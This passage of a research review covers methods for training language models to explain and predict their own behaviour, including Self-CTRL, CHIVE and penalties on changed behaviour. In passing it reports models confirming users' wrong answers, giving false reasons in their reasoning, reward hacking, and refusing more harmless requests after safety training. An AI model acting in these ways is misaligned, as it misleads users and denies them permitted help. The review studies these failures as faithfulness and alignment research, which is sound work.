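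A deeper weakness is that jurors check compliance instead of predicting behaviour. Under the rule "I may discuss medication in general terms", a general answer about medication complies, and a polite refusal might too. Both would score well, but a reader couldn't tell from the rule which to expect. The coin score doesn't have this problem, because every stated probability commits the model to some outcomes over others.

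The researchers first tried to make jurors predict, but the predicted probabilities varied too little to be useful for training, and the jurors tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether the rule implied it. The researchers therefore switched to having jurors check compliance. They consider this switch their biggest limitation and expect larger judge models to help.

Other methods that reward a model using its own outputs have similar problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a self-generated reward could follow correctness at first but later reflect only the model's confidence. In *Why2Speak* (2026), rewarding answers that depend on the model's reasoning did not make the reasoning more faithful, probably because a model could earn the reward if its answers depended on a block of reasoning being present, regardless of what the block contained.

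### When a model almost never refuses

The data also have to include requests that a rule covers and requests that it doesn't. If a researcher asks only about sparrows, eagles and gulls, "all birds can fly" fits the answers as well as a rule that excludes penguins. The researcher can tell the two rules apart only by asking about a bird that can't fly.

Self-CTRL ran into this problem with Qwen3-8B, which complied with almost everything in the training requests. The jury was nearly unanimous from the start, so the candidates in a group scored about the same, which left little signal for training. A vague rule did as well as a precise one because both allowed the model to comply.

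Agreement on Qwen's rules started high and levelled off at around 0.8, close to Llama's final score, but the rules helped Gemini far less in predicting Qwen's responses. Gemini still predicted refusals poorly. Judged by the training reward alone, the two models would have looked equally successful. Behaviour training still made Qwen safer on HarmBench, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

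The researchers recommend adding requests near the boundary of each rule, including some that the model refuses, but they left this for later work. Finding such requests takes some knowledge of where the boundary is, which the explanation was supposed to provide. A practical procedure might repeatedly use the current rule to write test requests, then revise the rule based on the model's responses.

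### Keeping the untrained side still

Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the reward for changing behaviour, but the same parameters produce both the explanations and the responses, so training one can alter the other. HarmBench failures fell somewhat even in the run that trained only explanations. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour itself.

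To limit this drift, the Self-CTRL researchers save samples from the original model before training, then penalise the model during training if those samples become less probable. In the rules experiment, they used this penalty when training only the explanation or only the behaviour, but not in the mixed run, which is meant to change both.

Penalising changes in behaviour may also help a model describe its current behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue, such as a user's hint, were removed. The target predictions came from the original model and stayed fixed even as the model's behaviour shifted. With a penalty on such shifts, the trained model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. Where the two differed, the explanations matched the current behaviour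 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals.

Without the penalty, the explanations instead described the original model better. Guo and colleagues also used activation patching, which changes a model's internal values. In the model trained with the penalty, changes that shifted its answers also tended to shift its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without it. This suggests that the penalty led the model to use some of the same internal processing for both, which agreement between texts alone can't show.

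Guo and colleagues think the training predictions have to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. One of their experiments, which varied the learning rate, gave evidence against this, so other conditions probably matter too. Self-CTRL depends less on records of the model's past behaviour because it keeps sampling new behaviour during training.

### When the stated rule is a bad one

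Behaviour training made Llama safer because the rules it stated were better than its behaviour. If a model instead stated a rule of agreeing with whatever the user believes, the same reward would favour the most agreeable responses, and training would make the model agree with users more consistently.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this risk with other methods. They gave open models various faults, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, but it increased sycophancy. Their sycophantic models would confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

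They also proved that sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one increases harm if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be harmful, and reduces harm if they are less likely to be. The increase grows with the number of samples. Self-CTRL reinforces high-scoring responses instead of keeping only one, so the proof doesn't cover it exactly. Even so, before training a model to follow its own rules, it makes sense for developers to test whether the responses that best fit those rules are also the ones they want.

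In Africa and Mani's experiments, much of the reduction in faults came from fine-tuning models on their own outputs without any selection. They did not test Self-CTRL, which could behave differently because it scores responses against a written rule that people can read and reject before training starts.

### Other limits

All the Self-CTRL runs used the same random seed. *Why2Speak* repeated one of its training runs with three seeds and found larger differences between seeds than between the rewards it compared. The rise in Gemini's accuracy from 70.6% to 94.9% is probably too large to be due to the choice of seed. Smaller differences, such as a gain of 0.81 for explanation training against 0.66 for mixed training, need repeated runs before anyone relies on them.

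The researchers warn that Self-CTRL could discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words, because it rewards behaviour the model can describe. They found little loss of performance in their experiments, but following a refusal rule is easier to describe than, say, choosing a good chess move. They recommend the method for areas where a short description of the desired behaviour is useful, and don't expect it to make a model consistent everywhere.

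The method also learns only from behaviour that appears during training. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, the eight responses that Self-CTRL samples at a time will almost never include a compliant one, so the rule "I always refuse" will keep its high score. The researchers did not test explanations on requests designed to break the rules, and they expect the method to miss such rare failures.

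## Tests on naturally occurring behaviour and on self-knowledge

Researchers chose the cases involving coins, safety rules and planted hints in advance, so they knew roughly what an accurate explanation would look like. Ordinary use also produces odd behaviour that nobody planned. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collect such behaviour and run experiments to look for its causes.

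Their procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), samples 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly real conversations from WildChat. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as investigator, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a fixed yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single response. The investigator then edits the prompt to test a possible cause and samples 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question for each one. Each behaviour gets roughly 10 to 15 such experiments. If the behaviour becomes much rarer after an edit, the edited part of the prompt was helping to cause it.

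### A misread function

For one prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script that contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the rounded number is from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9.

It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and left everything else alone, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

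| Prompt | Responses with the error (%, approximate) |
|---|---|
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87 |
| `a` and `b` | 3 |
| `a` and `min` | 17 |
| `max` and `offset` | 7 |
| `upper` and `lower` | 57 |
| `range` and `offset` | 20 |
| Original names, with a comment on what each parameter does | 73 |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93 |

Together, the two names suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma's summary matched the names instead of the arithmetic. Either name on its own caused few errors, and the rest of the script made no clear difference. With 30 responses per prompt, chance could explain the fall from 87% to 73% but not the fall to 3%. Gemma had worked through the arithmetic correctly before giving the wrong range, so a reader who relied on those steps would have predicted its summary incorrectly.

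The same procedure can expose false reasons. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason, but the show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

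Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into training data in two ways. One was a set of yes/no claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. The false claims were plausible because they came from causes that the investigator had thought worth testing.

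In training, each model saw a conversation that ended with its own response, then a claim, and had to answer yes or no. The labels were based on what the model actually did when the prompt changed. Qwen3-8B trained on 36,824 claims from investigations by Claude Opus. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model, trained on 40,368 claims from investigations it carried out on itself. The larger model's results therefore can't come from a stronger teacher, though much of EC-finetuning's gain might.

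The training carried over to new investigations, both on WildChat prompts and on conversations from PETRI, an automated tool in which one model tests another in long scenarios. The researchers measured predictions by the chance that a true claim gets a higher score than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Both models, each trained on its own behaviour, became substantially better at predicting it and ended within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training.

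For Gemma's behaviour, Opus scored 0.81 from the conversation alone, and three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not raise its score. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two.

Prediction training also helped with planted hints, although it did not target them. Some hints were a user's opinion about who was at fault in a Reddit post, and others were cues in exam questions, borrowed from Hase and Potts. The model's answer agreed with the hint in every test case, so the model had to work out whether it would have given the same answer without the hint.

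### Training a model to write explanations

The researchers point out that predicting the effect of an edit is of little use in itself, because anyone who can question the model can run the edited prompt instead. An open explanation could be more useful, since it can name a cause the reader hadn't considered. The researchers therefore also trained the same two models on the investigator's written reports, which list the causes of a behaviour, the experiments that support them and the causes the experiments ruled out.

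The hint tests show how different the two kinds of training were. The figures here are the percentages of cases in which the trained model blamed the hint, for answers that the hint had changed and answers that it had not:

| Model and hint | Prediction training: changed | Prediction training: unchanged | Explanation training: changed | Explanation training: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 82 | 9 | 84 | 82 |
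| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 83 | 53 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 11 | 0 | 61 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 45 | 1 | 70 | 29 |

After explanation training, Qwen3-8B attributed its answers to hints far more often than before, but it did so almost as often when the hints had made no difference. Its overall accuracy stayed at about one half. It had evidently learned to write explanations that mention a hint without learning when they are true. A test using only answers that a hint had changed would have shown a large improvement.

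The 397-billion-parameter model did learn to discriminate. Its accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68, a gain too large to be chance with 600 test cases. Opus scored 0.64. It did badly on the Reddit posts because it always gave the user's opinion as the cause.

Averaged over the two kinds of hint, the large model was slightly more accurate when explaining (0.68) than when predicting (about 0.64). After prediction training, it seldom answered yes, although its scores separated true claims from false ones better than those answers suggest. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that explanation training gave the model more information.

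The researchers also tested the explanations on behaviour from new investigations. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, judged the yes/no claims with and without the model's explanation. Before training, the explanations didn't help. After training, they made the weakest simulators more accurate and the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models stated specific causes confidently but were often wrong, and a strong simulator did better by reading the conversation alone.

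A study here would have reported success if it had used only a weak simulator, and harm if it had used only a strong one. EC-finetuning's results come from a single simulator, Claude-2. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations helped all five of its simulators, but it tested judgements about short, structured records, which are much easier to explain than unusual behaviour in long conversations.

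Karvonen and colleagues think these tests may understate what the models learned, because an explanation can be largely right without showing whether a claim about a particular edit is true. When they looked only at behaviour with one clear trigger, all the models trained on explanations mentioned that trigger more often. They treat this result as preliminary, because the same procedure produced both the training data and the test.

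### Whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself

A model that predicts its own behaviour may be using only what it learned from examples, as an outsider could. Or it may have privileged access, meaning that it can use information about its own internal state that an outsider lacks. To find out which, researchers train the model and a different model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour in new cases better than the second does, that is evidence of privileged access.

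Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on 23,944 claims about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other. Neither model had an advantage over the other on claims about its own behaviour. This suggests that the training data helped by providing information about a model, which another model could learn just as well.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had found a large advantage with the same pair of models on a narrower task. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained both models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change if the hint were removed, and to what. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored only 8.9%, so any privileged access it had helped little until it was trained to report the result.

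Part of this gap may come from a shortcut. Qwen can predict its answer without the hint by answering the question again, while Llama has to learn which mistakes Qwen makes. This shortcut is less useful for the CHIVE claims, because the behaviour often depends on a long response to an edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Privileged access may be a fragile effect, or their more varied data may require so much general learning about the model that any advantage would appear only with more training.

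A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites the original version of this test in support of privileged access, while Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding none. Both are right, because the original study included more than one experiment and the results differed.

In the main experiment, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about simple properties of a response they hadn't yet written. For example, a model might have to give the second character of its answer to "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal?" It could not write out any reasoning first. After training on about 30,000 examples, the models faced new kinds of question:

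| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Prediction by the same model (%) | Prediction by the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 70B) |

Llama was much better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model overall. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

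The result that Karvonen and colleagues cite comes from a further experiment on predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Both were well above the 50% baseline, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behaviour by internally simulating its answer and then identifying the relevant property. This would fit their finding that models failed on properties of longer responses, such as the name of a story's main character, and the null result on CHIVE's long responses. It doesn't explain why Li and colleagues found an advantage with hints and the earlier study didn't. One possible reason is that GPT-4o was much stronger than Llama 70B, so its general ability could have offset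 an advantage that Llama had.

Even if a model predicts its own behaviour clearly better than another model does, it may not have access to its own workings, because its guesses will tend to match its behaviour either way. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, warn that the advantage may arise because the two models differ in training data or in what they learn easily.

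Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much similarity between models matters. They trained several models to describe features (patterns of internal activity that respond to a particular kind of text) inside Llama-3.1-8B. A judge gave Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features 76.2 out of 100. Its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, which is not significantly different, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1. The survey also reports that models predict their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predict other models'.

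### Explanations after the behaviour has changed

All these methods train a model on records of its behaviour, but training can change that behaviour. Collecting new records is expensive. The investigations for Qwen3-8B's training data cost about $26,000 in Claude Opus fees. So it matters whether explanations learned from old records still fit the model after training.

Binder and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model's self-predictions follow changes in its behaviour. They took a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without further training in self-prediction, the model predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time on prompts where the two differed.

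Guo and colleagues studied the question more fully. Suppose a model originally answers A with a hint and B without it, so the training label states that removing the hint would change the answer from A to B. During training, the model's behaviour drifts until it answers B either way. It will still predict a change if it merely repeats what it was taught, but if its explanations follow its behaviour, it will predict no change, contradicting the training label.

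Their training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first part makes the recorded explanation $e$ more probable as the reply to $q$, the question about removing the hint. The second part penalises changes in behaviour. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities $p$ for a response $y$ to an ordinary input $x$ have moved from the original model's probabilities $p_0$. If the original model gave one of two answers a probability of 0.7 and the trained model gives it 0.5, the penalty is 0.08. If the probabilities haven't changed, the penalty is zero. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

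With $\lambda = 1$, Qwen3-8B's explanations on exam questions matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time, although every label came from the original behaviour. Even a penalty weight of 0.005 was enough to produce the effect. The researchers also found it in four other models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

The new behaviour might have been easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly 88% of the time. Because both models started out identical, this comparison avoids some of the differences that complicate the comparison of Qwen with Llama.

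The model's explanations also matched behaviour it had learned from other training. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without explanations. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time, and from nonsense questions it had never seen 79.8% of the time. A model without the nonsense training could explain the trained model's behaviour only at chance. In four further tests, the researchers mixed in more realistic training data, such as warm, empathetic replies or direct refusals. In each test, the explanations fitted the changed behaviour better than the original behaviour.

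### How far the old records can be wrong

Fixed records must still match the model's behaviour to some extent. In one experiment, the researchers rewrote the labels at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were random errors. The explanations followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels matched, but became altogether inaccurate at 60% or below.

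The 70% figure is not a general threshold. In another experiment, all the explanation labels came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose labels matched Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's labels differ from Qwen's systematically, which may do less damage than random errors. The experiment with random errors also used a learning rate five times higher, because noisy labels did little harm at the usual rate.

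Higher learning rates made the effect stronger, and the kind of fine-tuning also mattered. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters whose number depends on the rank, the effect appeared only at a rank of 96 or more. Karvonen and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 64 for Qwen3-8B, so their training may have been too limited to produce such an effect. They also tried penalising changes in behaviour, which kept Qwen3-8B close to the original but did not improve its predictions.

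One set of recorded answers can therefore be enough for a developer if a penalty keeps the model's behaviour close to them. The evidence comes from narrow tasks, with each model trained and tested on one kind of cue. Like Self-CTRL, the method needs behaviour that varies. The evidence also doesn't extend to EC-finetuning as published, which trained LLaMA-2 on answers that Claude-2 wrote, with no reported penalty on changed behaviour.
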